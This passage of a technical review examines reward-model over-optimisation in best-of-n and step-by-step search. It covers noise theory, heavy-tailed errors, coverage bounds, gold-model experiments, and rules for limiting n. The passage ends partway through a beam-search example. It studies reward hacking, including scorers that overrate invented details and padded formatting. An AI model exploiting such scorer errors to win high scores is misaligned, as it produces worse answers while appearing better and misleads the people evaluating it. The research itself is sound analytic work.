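| Train a second reward model on fresh comparisons from the same source and use it to rescore the winners | It overrates many of the same winners | Much of the overrating disappears |
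| Add the same number of comparisons from ordinary samples or from a strong search, then test on new prompts | Those from the search help much more | The two help about equally |
| Change the source of the comparisons but keep their number and the scorer's average accuracy the same | The decline starts at a different n | It starts at about the same n |
| Compare two searches that reach the same score with candidates that are equally good on average | The search that strays further from the training data does worse | Both do about equally well |

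Errors that remain after the first test could also come from a bias the judges share, such as the preference for long answers that the inverse-reinforcement-learning survey describes. A second reward model would learn it too. Unlike a gap, such a bias should also show up on ordinary responses when a better measure of quality is available.

One experiment by Gui and colleagues comes close to isolating a mismatch. They kept the same reward model, based on Tulu 3, and the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems, and changed only the model's input. With the question and answer as input, accuracy peaked at n = 64 and showed no clear decline by n = 256. With only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by about 6 percentage points. Hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the change of format may have mattered more than the missing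 question. The experiment shows that an unfamiliar input can produce over-optimisation even when the candidates and the search stay the same, but it doesn't test the effect of gaps in the training data's coverage of responses.

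## What theory says about picking the best of many noisy scores

The explanation of over-optimisation that involves no mismatch between training and use begins with the simplest model of an imperfect scorer:

score = true reward + noise.

The noise is the reward model's error on a response. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but its error differs between responses. In the theoretical model, these errors are random draws that are independent of true reward and have mean zero and standard deviation σ.

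### How far the winner is overrated

Suppose that all n candidates are equally good. The highest score then goes to the candidate with the luckiest error, and it overstates that candidate's quality by M, the largest of n errors. If the errors are Gaussian, then for any t > 0,

exp(t E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ n E[exp(tε)] = n exp(t²σ²/2),

where ε is a single error. The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because exp(tM) is one of n positive terms and so can't exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (log n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log n)/σ, so

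E[M] ≤ σ√(2 log n).

For n = 10, 100 and 1,000, this bound is 2.15σ, 3.03σ and 3.72σ, while the exact averages are 1.54σ, 2.51σ and 3.24σ. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada subtract σ(log log n + log 4π)/(2√(2 log n)) from the bound to get a more precise approximation. The bound also applies when the candidates differ in quality, because the winner's error is at most the largest error in the pool.

### Why equal Gaussian noise never causes a decline

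An overrated winner can still be better than the winner of a smaller pool. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the case where true reward is Gaussian as well. With both means set to zero, the expected true reward of a response with score s is

E[r | s] = s × Var(r) / (Var(r) + σ²).

If true reward and noise both have variance 1, half of any score is luck. Best-of-n then gives the following averages.

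| n | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows with n, but so does true reward.

True reward doesn't have to be Gaussian for this to hold. Let p(r) be any distribution of true reward over a bounded range, and let G(s) be the expected true reward of a response with score s. By Bayes' rule,

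p(r | s) ∝ p(r) exp(−(s − r)²/2σ²) ∝ p(r) exp(−r²/2σ²) exp(sr/σ²).

A higher s changes only the last factor, and it increases the weight of large r more than that of small r, so the average of r rises. Differentiating gives the slope that Gui and colleagues report:

G′(s) = Var(r | s)/σ² ≥ 0.

Adding one more candidate to a pool of n can't lower the highest score. Because all the candidates come from one population and the search uses only their scores, a winner with score s has expected true reward G(s). Since G never decreases, the winner's expected true reward can't fall either. This holds for each prompt separately, so it also holds on average over prompts with different populations and values of σ.

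The condition that the candidates come from one population matters. Suppose a developer starts with one response of true reward 1 and adds responses of true reward 0, all scored with noise of standard deviation 1. With one added response, the better response gets the highest score 76% of the time. With 999 added, it does so about 2% of the time, even though the noise is Gaussian and has the same spread for every response.

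In best-of-n, all the samples come from the same base policy, so under equal Gaussian noise search errors don't improve the result on average. Each extra sample reduces the expected loss from search error or leaves it unchanged. Gao and colleagues did observe a decline, and they conclude that either their noise violates the formula's assumptions or something other than noise is responsible. They think the main cause is that optimisation moves the responses away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the reward model may keep rewarding length where it no longer helps.

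### Errors with heavy tails

A high score can come from a good response or from a large error. As the score rises, the evidence for a good response depends on how quickly large errors become improbable. Gui and colleagues work out three cases for independent noise and bounded true reward:

- With Gaussian noise, the expected true reward of the winner approaches the maximum as n grows.
- With Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, it levels off. Suppose 30% of responses are correct, a correct response has true reward 1 and an incorrect one 0, and the noise has scale 1. An extreme score then multiplies the odds of correctness by e, from 3:7 to about 8:7, so accuracy never exceeds 54%, however large n is.
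- With heavier tails, such as those of a power law, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality. Expected true reward rises at first and then returns to the base policy's average.

They also find that expected true reward never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true reward, if and only if the logarithm of the noise density is concave. Gaussian and Laplace noise both satisfy this condition.

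True reward may not start to fall until n is far too large to be practical. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512 with noise from Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails at fewer degrees of freedom. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, true reward rose and then fell in every run. With 30, it was still rising at n = 512, even though the theory guarantees an eventual decline.

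Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a limit on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's outputs have moved from the base policy's, doesn't protect against such errors if the scores are heavy-tailed. For example, if the chance of a score above t is 1/t², the average score is 2. A policy that gives a response scoring above one million once in 100,000 times, and otherwise matches the base policy, has an average score of about 22. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.00015, and its average true reward has hardly changed.

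Their second result is closer to best-of-n. They keep only responses that score above a threshold, then raise the threshold. If the errors are independent of true reward and have much heavier tails, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because nearly all of a very high score is then usually error.

Independent noise, whatever its distribution, also can't make best-of-n worse on average than a single sample. With the same error, a better response scores higher than a worse one, so it is at least as likely to be selected. The errors of some real reward models therefore can't be independent noise. On a code-writing task, Gui and colleagues found three reward models whose selections got worse from the start, with accuracy falling by 8 to 17 percentage points as n grew from 1 to 32.

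Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave roughly Gaussian scores to 16,000 responses by Llama 7B-chat. A search for high-scoring token strings reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the best string had a log-probability of about −1,340. Kwa and colleagues therefore suggest that the decline Gao and colleagues observed came from errors that depend on true reward. They also allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

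### Errors that are larger for worse responses

Gaussian errors can cause a decline if their size depends on the quality of the response. Yano and colleagues analyse questions with right and wrong answers, where correct responses have scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and incorrect ones μ_w and σ_w. If correct responses score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

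n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

When μ_c = 1, μ_w = 0 and σ_c = 1, n* is about 7 if σ_w is 1.5, about 3,000 if σ_w is 1.25, and about 5 × 10²¹ if σ_w is 1.1. A modest change in spread therefore determines whether the decline starts almost at once or never matters. The formula ignores the proportion of correct responses and doesn't give the exact peak, so these values are only orders of magnitude.

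*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes for true reward as optimisation increases: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise then a fall, and a fall then a rise. Yano and colleagues derive the same four shapes from two facts about the scores. Going from one sample to two helps if a correct response outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. When the number of samples, n, is very large, the result depends only on whether correct or incorrect responses have the heavier upper tail of scores. Pairwise accuracy therefore predicts only the start of the curve. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulated failures, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

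It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true reward. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with true reward between −1 and 1 have errors with standard deviation 2, and all other scores are exact. A score of 5 is then almost 5,000 times as likely to come from one of these middling responses as from a response that is really worth 5. As the score grows without limit, expected true reward approaches only 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but Gaussian errors still favour the best of the middling responses.)

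### Errors on responses that the base policy rarely writes

A scorer can also be reliable on everything except a rare kind of response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes two phases of best-of-n. At small n the reward model guides selection well, but at large n the pool begins to include atypical responses, which the reward model scores inaccurately because its training data covered them poorly.

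Suppose that ordinary responses behave as in the table of Gaussian averages above, but one sample in 1,000 is a bad response with true reward −3 and a higher score than any ordinary response. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Chance of a bad response in the pool | Expected true reward without it | Expected true reward with it |
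|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −1.05 |

Expected true reward peaks at about 1.37, near n = 60. At n = 10 the flaw lowers it by 0.04, which a developer could easily miss. At n = 1,000 the flaw makes best-of-n worse than a single sample.

As in the earlier example with four outputs, a small n helps only because the search usually misses the bad response. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two scorers differ only in the true reward of their top-scoring fraction δ of responses. Their expected true rewards under best-of-n then differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of true reward. A test with few samples per prompt is therefore weak evidence about larger n. In this example, only about 3% of 32-sample pools would contain the bad response.

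### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove bounds that don't depend on a particular kind of noise. They assume that the scorer's mean squared error, averaged over the base policy's responses, is ε². They compare the selected response with those of a better policy π*, and define the base policy's coverage of π* as

C = the average, over responses y from π*, of π*(y)/π_base(y).

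If π* always produces the same response and the base policy produces it once in 50 samples, then C = 50. A smaller C means better coverage.

Leaving out constant factors, they show that the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most

R C log(R/ε)/n + √n ε,

where R is the maximum reward and n is at least of order C log(R/ε). The first term is the risk that the samples contain nothing as good as π* would write, and it shrinks as n grows. This risk is part of the loss from search error when the scorer ranks π*'s responses highest.

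The second term is the loss caused by the scorer's errors. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n samples, so the probability of returning any given response is at most n times the probability of drawing it in a single sample. The scorer's mean squared error on the returned response is therefore at most nε², and its average error is at most √n ε.

This bound can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the scorer overrates one response by 1 and scores all others correctly. If that response has probability 0.001, then ε² = 0.001. At n = 10 the bound on the average error is 0.1, but the actual figure is at most 0.01. At n = 1,000 the bound is 1 and the actual figure can be 0.63. The bound is nearly tight when the error is concentrated on responses with probability about 1/n. Huang and colleagues use such rare responses to prove that the loss can grow like √n ε, up to logarithmic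 factors.

The best n balances the two terms. With C and R fixed, it guarantees a loss of order ε^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms, and Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n can't do better in general. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below about √C ε/4. The difference matters when the scorer is accurate. If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, which is ten times as large. Best-of-n achieves a loss of order ε under a stricter form of coverage, which limits how much more probable any single response can be under π* than under the base policy.

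The weakness of best-of-n in this analysis is that one number has two jobs. A large n is needed to find good responses, and a small n is needed to avoid overrated ones. Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two. It multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by the weight

w(y) = max(0, (score(y) − λ)/β),

where β sets the degree of caution and λ makes the weights average 1. The program estimates λ from n samples. It then draws up to n new ones, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first that it accepts.

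Suppose the base policy produces four responses equally often, with scores 0, 1, 2 and 9. With β = 2, λ is 1.5, and the method returns the top-scoring response 94% of the time and the second-highest 6%. With β = 10, λ is −7, and the method returns the top-scoring response only 40% of the time.

No response can become more than R/β + 1 times as probable as it was under the base policy, however large n is. With the right β, the method achieves a loss of order √C ε, the best possible up to a constant, and this guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. But the right β depends on ε and C, which a developer usually doesn't know. The method has search error by design, because it often returns a response other than the highest-scoring one sampled.

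### When the measure is win rate

Sriraman and Block question the measures used in the analysis by Huang and colleagues, which Block co-wrote. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error but not which responses best-of-n selects. Where people only compare responses in pairs, the average of a numerical true reward may mean little. Sriraman and Block instead use win rate, the probability that the selected response is better than a fresh sample from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. They measure the scorer's error, e, by how often the scorer disagrees with true reward about which of two base-policy samples is better.

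Up to constants, the win rate of best-of-n then falls short of that of π* by at most

n e log(1/e) + E_M, with M = n/log(1/e).

E_M measures coverage by adding up, over all responses, the amount by which π*'s probability exceeds M times the base policy's. The first term rises with n and the second falls, as in the earlier bound. But here Sriraman and Block prove that no method can beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n by more than a logarithmic factor.

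The two results differ because a rare response can have a large effect on average reward but only a small one on win rate. In the example with the bad response, the win rate falls from about 85% at n = 60 to 36% at n = 1,000. If the bad response had a true reward of −300 instead of −3, those percentages would hardly change, but expected true reward at n = 1,000 would fall from −1.05 to about −189. Win rate is a reasonable measure for the style of a chat reply but a poor one where a single response can do great harm, because it counts every loss equally, however bad the response.

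Sriraman and Block also note that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, best-of-n with a well-tuned n mostly did better than the pessimistic method or needed fewer samples. The win rate of best-of-n still declines if n is too large, so they propose a simpler safeguard: return a random response from the top n/M candidates. With n = 1,000 and M = 50, this means picking one of the top 20. In the example with true reward −3, the chance of returning a bad response drops from 63% to about 5%, and expected true reward is about 1.47, slightly above the best for plain best-of-n at any n.

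Both analyses take the scorer's error as given. Hanneke and colleagues point out that such work leaves open how much preference data it takes to learn a scorer that accurate.

### What the base policy protects against

The base policy acts as a prior over outputs, making some improbable regardless of their score. This protection is different from a failure to find the maximum. Best-of-n would draw the token string that Kwa and colleagues found, which has a log-probability of −1,340, about once in 10⁵⁸² samples. A search that edits tokens directly to raise the score can reach such a string within a few hours.

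A search can miss the maximum by a wide margin and still return gibberish, as two of the searches by Zhang and colleagues did, because no base policy kept them among sensible texts. Search errors are useful in best-of-n mainly because the search misses outputs that the base policy rarely writes. This protection weakens as n grows, because the limit on a response's probability is n times its base probability. The pessimistic method and the random choice from the top n/M keep that limit fixed as n grows.

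In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the extreme case of this argument, in which an agent knows its environment fully and chooses the best possible policy for a fixed proxy reward, so it makes no search errors. In the simplest version of their model, the possible outcomes fall into L groups, and only one group, chosen at random, will be attainable. The designer doesn't know in advance which one. The agent then picks the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For this to be safe, the outcome with the highest proxy reward must be a safe one in most groups.

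If 1% of outcomes are safe and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time, the proxy must carry at least 2.3 bits of information about true reward per group. For a million groups, that is 2.3 million bits, and each judgement of which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit. A random policy may be safe without any of this information, because it lacks the competence to bring about unusual outcomes.

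The calculation assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a judgement about one outcome gives no information about similar ones. Reward models generalise, which should reduce the amount of information needed. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to future work.

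They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now draws its policy from the distribution

P(π) ∝ P₀(π) exp(λ × expected proxy reward of π),

where P₀ is a base distribution over policies and λ is the optimisation pressure. As long as some policies in P₀ are really better than others, then for any positive number of bits, however small, there are a proxy that uses no more than that and a λ above zero that together do better than P₀. To see why, start at λ = 0. The expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under P₀, between the proxy and true rewards of the policies. A proxy that is even slightly informative makes this covariance positive, so a little pressure helps. With much more pressure, the agent concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy rewards, where a positive average relationship guarantees nothing.

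The theorem shows that a useful λ exists for some proxy, but doesn't provide a way to find it or to check whether a particular reward model is such a proxy. Limiting the pressure also limits the benefit, since the policy stays close to P₀ even where the proxy is right.

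## Best-of-n experiments in which the true reward is known

In theory, true reward can keep rising, level off or fall as n grows. Finding out which happens with a real reward model requires knowing the true reward of the responses that model selects. Asking people to judge thousands of responses to every prompt would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used the scores of a separate, large reward model as the true reward.

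### A large reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold reward model, has 6 billion parameters and comes from OpenAI's earlier work on InstructGPT. Its score is the true reward by definition within the experiment. The base policy generated pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These models then selected responses by best-of-n, and the gold model scored the selected responses.

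The experimenter doesn't need new samples for every n. Once both models have scored a pool of N responses, the program sorts the pool by the reward model's score, from lowest to highest. If best-of-n draws n of these responses at random, it returns the one in position i with probability

C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is because the other n − 1 responses must all come from the i − 1 that score lower. For example, suppose a pool contains four responses whose true rewards are 0, 2, 3 and 1, in ascending order of score.

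| n | Chance of returning each response, in the same order | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |

Only n differs between the rows, so the whole change in true reward comes from searching harder. At n = 4 the search is exact over the pool and returns a response worth 1, although the pool contains one worth 3. The loss from model error is therefore 2 in every row. True reward falls after n = 2 because the search more often finds the response that the scorer wrongly ranks first. When average true reward falls as n grows in a real experiment, the reward model must be misranking some of its high-scoring responses.

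### The rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of search by the KL divergence between the selected responses and the base policy's. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at score percentile u by n uⁿ⁻¹, where u runs from 0 to 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses:

KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

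since log u averages −1/n among the winners. The formula assumes that no responses tie. If the base policy always wrote the same response, the real divergence would be zero for every n, so in general the formula gives an upper limit.

With d = √KL, and with the base policy's average true reward set to zero, they found that the average true reward R of the winners followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. They chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well.

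The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so true reward peaks at d = α/2β, where its value is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak's height, but by the formula it is the peak's location.) If the peak is at d = 2, then KL = 4 and n is about 147. The formula gives the following values.

| n | KL | d | Gain in true reward, as a share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 83% |
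| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 66% |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0% |

The decline is slow because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. A developer who used 1,000 samples instead of 147 would waste most of the computation but lose little quality. But the peak's position is sensitive to the reward model. Doubling β with α fixed would halve the peak gain and move the peak from n = 147 to about n = 6.

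α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's number of parameters. Larger reward models had a smaller β and reached higher true reward. More comparisons also raised true reward and reduced the decline, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. New comparisons helped more than repeated passes through the same ones. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons.

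The size of the base policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gave better responses before selection than one with 1.2 billion, and gained less from selection. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL, and therefore almost the same n, for both policies. The gap between the reward model's score and true reward was also nearly the same.

KL is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning against the same reward models needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the responses and to over-optimise them. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, when they trained language models directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

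### Why the reward model errs

A decline in true reward shows that the reward model misranks responses near the top of its range, but not why. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the slope of the reward model's own score to noise, and β mostly to the move away from the training data. This is their interpretation of a fitted curve, and noise that is larger for bad responses could produce a similar shape.

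Mistaken labels can't have caused the reward model's errors, because the gold model labelled every pair according to its own scores. A difference in source between the training pairs and the candidates is an unlikely cause, because the policy wrote both. The remaining possible causes include the limited size of the network, the limited number of comparisons, and the rarity in training of the kinds of responses that win when n is large. Larger reward models and more data both helped, so the experiments don't isolate one of these causes.

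An experimenter can also create the error deliberately. In one experiment in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, a small language model wrote 60,000 summaries. Each summary's score equalled its true reward, except in the top few per cent of scores, where the researchers made better summaries score lower. This design can measure the damage from a known fault, but can't show that real reward models have it.

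Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, looked for the features that real reward models overrate. They collected pairs of responses to the same prompt with nearly equal gold scores but very different scores from the reward model. The responses with the higher scores tended to have more formatting, bullet points, closing summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers. Wang and colleagues then removed such features from selected responses and scored them again. In one reinforcement-learning run, formatting accounted for 35% of the overrating. In best-of-n, all the removed features together accounted for little of the overrating.

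Two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama, had the same accuracy of 79.8% but made different errors. On questions about laws, novels and towns that don't exist, the Qwen-based model scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty, while the gold models scored them about one standard deviation below it. The Llama-based model gave invented details no advantage when a Qwen language model wrote the responses. Average accuracy therefore doesn't show which bad responses a larger search will find.

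### How much the training comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the highest achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence from the base policy that the developer allows.

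They derive this from a simplified model with a large collection of possible responses. The true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A judge makes the M comparisons before anyone knows the prompt. The policy then sees the comparisons and the prompt, and chooses a response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain Δ over the base policy satisfies

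Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits. The first comes from the KL budget. For any function f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus log(average of exp(f) under the base policy). Taking f = t(r − μ), where r is true reward and t is any positive number, gives

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about responses they don't include, so the expected reward of those responses is μ. The policy's expected gain is therefore no more than that from the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

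Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to these limits. They choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which takes at most M comparisons and gives the complete ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the suitable responses and picks the best. When K and M are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound, because log √M is half of log M. The result also holds when the judge makes random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

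For best-of-n with fixed p, the bounds imply that the largest useful n grows at least as fast as √M and at most in proportion to M. Extra data brings little benefit by comparison. Even if every response suits every prompt (p = 1), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

The law limits how high true reward can go but doesn't predict that it will decline. The scorer in the proof gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any policy's average score then equals its average true reward, so a policy that raises the average score can't lower the average true reward. Over-optimisation requires a scorer whose scores differ from these expected values, as those of trained networks do.

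Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model built on Llama, and trained Qwen reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data covered 1,000 prompts, with 300 comparisons each. For testing, a language model wrote 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. The researchers trained reward models on M comparisons, for ten values of M between 600 and 300,000. For each M, they found the n with the highest average true reward, and they fitted a + b·f(M) to these peaks.

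For the smallest reward model, f(M) = √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3% and M explained 57.1%. When the judge's random mistakes changed 33.6% of the labels, log M fitted slightly better than √log M (95.4% against 95.1%). √log M fitted better for the larger reward models, and selecting responses with exponential weights instead of best-of-n gave similar results. The diminishing returns are therefore clear, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker.

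The experiment tests the theory only loosely, for two reasons. First, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the effect of more comparisons can't be separated from the effect of more varied ones. Second, best-of-8,192 has a KL of only about 8. If the law is taken literally, more data stops helping once log(1 + 2pM) reaches 8. True reward was still growing with M at 300,000 comparisons, so p would have to be at most about 0.5%. The experiment doesn't measure p, and the constant a in the fit can absorb much of p's effect.

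The analysis covers only the height of the peak, so the fitted law doesn't show whether true reward fell or just levelled off after the peak, at larger n.

### Experiments without a decline

Wang and colleagues looked for a rise and then a fall in true reward as n increased in best-of-n, and found no such decline up to n = 256. They drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from three small language models, and used the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the true reward.

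The reward models still overrated the winners. If the reward model's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by only 1.5, then 25% of the reward model's gain is unmatched by a gain in true quality. At n = 64, the unmatched share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. More data brought the score closer to true reward, even though there was no decline in true reward to prevent.

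Reinforcement learning moved the language models much further from their starting point, and true reward again mostly levelled off. Wang and colleagues attribute this plateau to a penalty on KL divergence. Their best-of-n result doesn't contradict that of Gao and colleagues, who searched up to n = 60,000 and included much smaller reward models. Wang and colleagues used reward models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and true reward could still begin to decline beyond n = 256.

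### Errors in the stand-in

The gold model is right by definition in a study of how one scorer imitates another, but it can be wrong about what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't capture over-optimisation caused by that difference. One of their sample questions shows the problem. It is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the usual answer is a sponge.

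| n | Subject of the selected answer | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score is highest for the response chosen at n = 30,000, but a person who knows the riddle would stop at n = 10. One question is weak evidence about the averages, but it shows that a harder search can exploit an error that the reward model and the gold model share. If both overrate long answers, for example, the gold score may keep rising while people find the responses worse, and the experiment then understates over-optimisation. The gold model can also underrate an unusual but good response, which would make a decline look worse than it is.

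The gold model and the reward model are more likely to share errors when they are similar. Gao and colleagues used only models with the GPT-3 architecture, and they name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues used different model families for the gold model and the reward models. This should reduce shared errors, but it can't remove a bias that both families learned from similar data.

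Wang and colleagues' two gold models had a correlation of 0.925 and agreed on 91.4% of the pairs in a test set. Language models from two other families, used as outside judges, agreed with the gold score on 85 to 87% of pairs. One of these judges often chose inconsistently when the order of the responses changed, and its figure excludes those pairs. This agreement supports using the gold score for ordinary comparisons, but it is weaker evidence about the winners of best-of-10,000, because a harder search selects them for being extreme.

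### Predicting the harmful n

Tasks with checkable answers need no stand-in for the true reward. Gui and colleagues used such tasks to test whether the top of a reward model's score range can be used to predict how large n can safely be. They call the relation between high scores and true reward tail calibration. It depends on the curve Q(u), the average true reward of responses at score percentile u.

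One more sample changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. Going from n samples to n + 1 therefore changes average true reward by

∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

Here uⁿ is the probability that all n existing responses lie below percentile u, and 1 − u is the probability that the new one lies above it. Their product is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the hundredth sample's effect on true reward depends most on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of true reward against n can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, true reward either does the same as n grows or moves in only one direction, so a developer can safely stop increasing n at the first decline.

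They tested this on the 65 combinations of reward model and task described earlier, which have 32 responses to each prompt. For each combination, they split the prompts in half. On one half, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the average accuracy of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, they chose the n that worked best on that half and applied it to the other.

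Limiting n clearly helped in nine of the 130 halves, eight of them from the code-writing task. In the six combinations whose top-scoring responses were worse than average, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. The gain averaged over all 65 combinations was under one point. Eurus-RM-7B was the only reward model whose accuracy clearly rose and then fell. It peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at n = 32.

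When a limit would help in one half but not the other, the tail measure identified the first as riskier 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97.2%, but only the tail measure also indicates which values of n are at risk. In a separate test, four reward models selected answers on two mathematics benchmarks, with 256 answers per problem. None of the eight curves showed a clear decline when the reward models received their normal input.

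This method needs correct answers for a sample of prompts, but Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs only the scores. After sampling at least 32 responses to a prompt, a program fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to their scores. It treats the group with the higher mean as correct and the other as incorrect. If the lower-scoring group has the wider spread, the program estimates n*, the number of responses at which that group's best scores catch up with the higher-scoring group's, and stops sampling at n*.

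They tested the rule on 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. The accuracy of best-of-n improved, levelled off or fell, depending on the data and the reward model. Incorrect responses often had more widely spread scores than correct ones, as the theory of the decline requires. With a reward model especially prone to over-optimisation, the rule gave higher accuracy than plain best-of-n and used fewer samples on the datasets where accuracy declined. It brought no gain where accuracy kept rising.

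The rule fails when the higher-scoring group consists of wrong answers, which is also when a warning would be most useful. Yano and colleagues found such cases rare and added a safeguard, but the scores alone can't rule them out. Gui and colleagues also found that the spread of the top scores, used without correctness labels, identified the riskier half only 35.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

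## Step-by-step search guided by process reward models

In best-of-n, the reward model's errors affect only which response the system returns, because the base policy has already written all of them. In step-by-step search, a process reward model's errors also affect which complete solutions are reached, because its scores for partial solutions determine which ones the search extends.

Guiding each step of a search with a process reward model makes model error and search error hard to separate. If the model scores a good partial solution too low, the search prunes it and may miss the highest-scoring complete solution, so a model error has caused a search error. If it scores a bad one too high, the search uses its compute budget on continuations that don't reach a good solution.

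Suppose that a beam search of width 1 must choose between two first steps.

| First step | Score of the step | Score of its best complete solution | Is that solution correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | yes |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | no |

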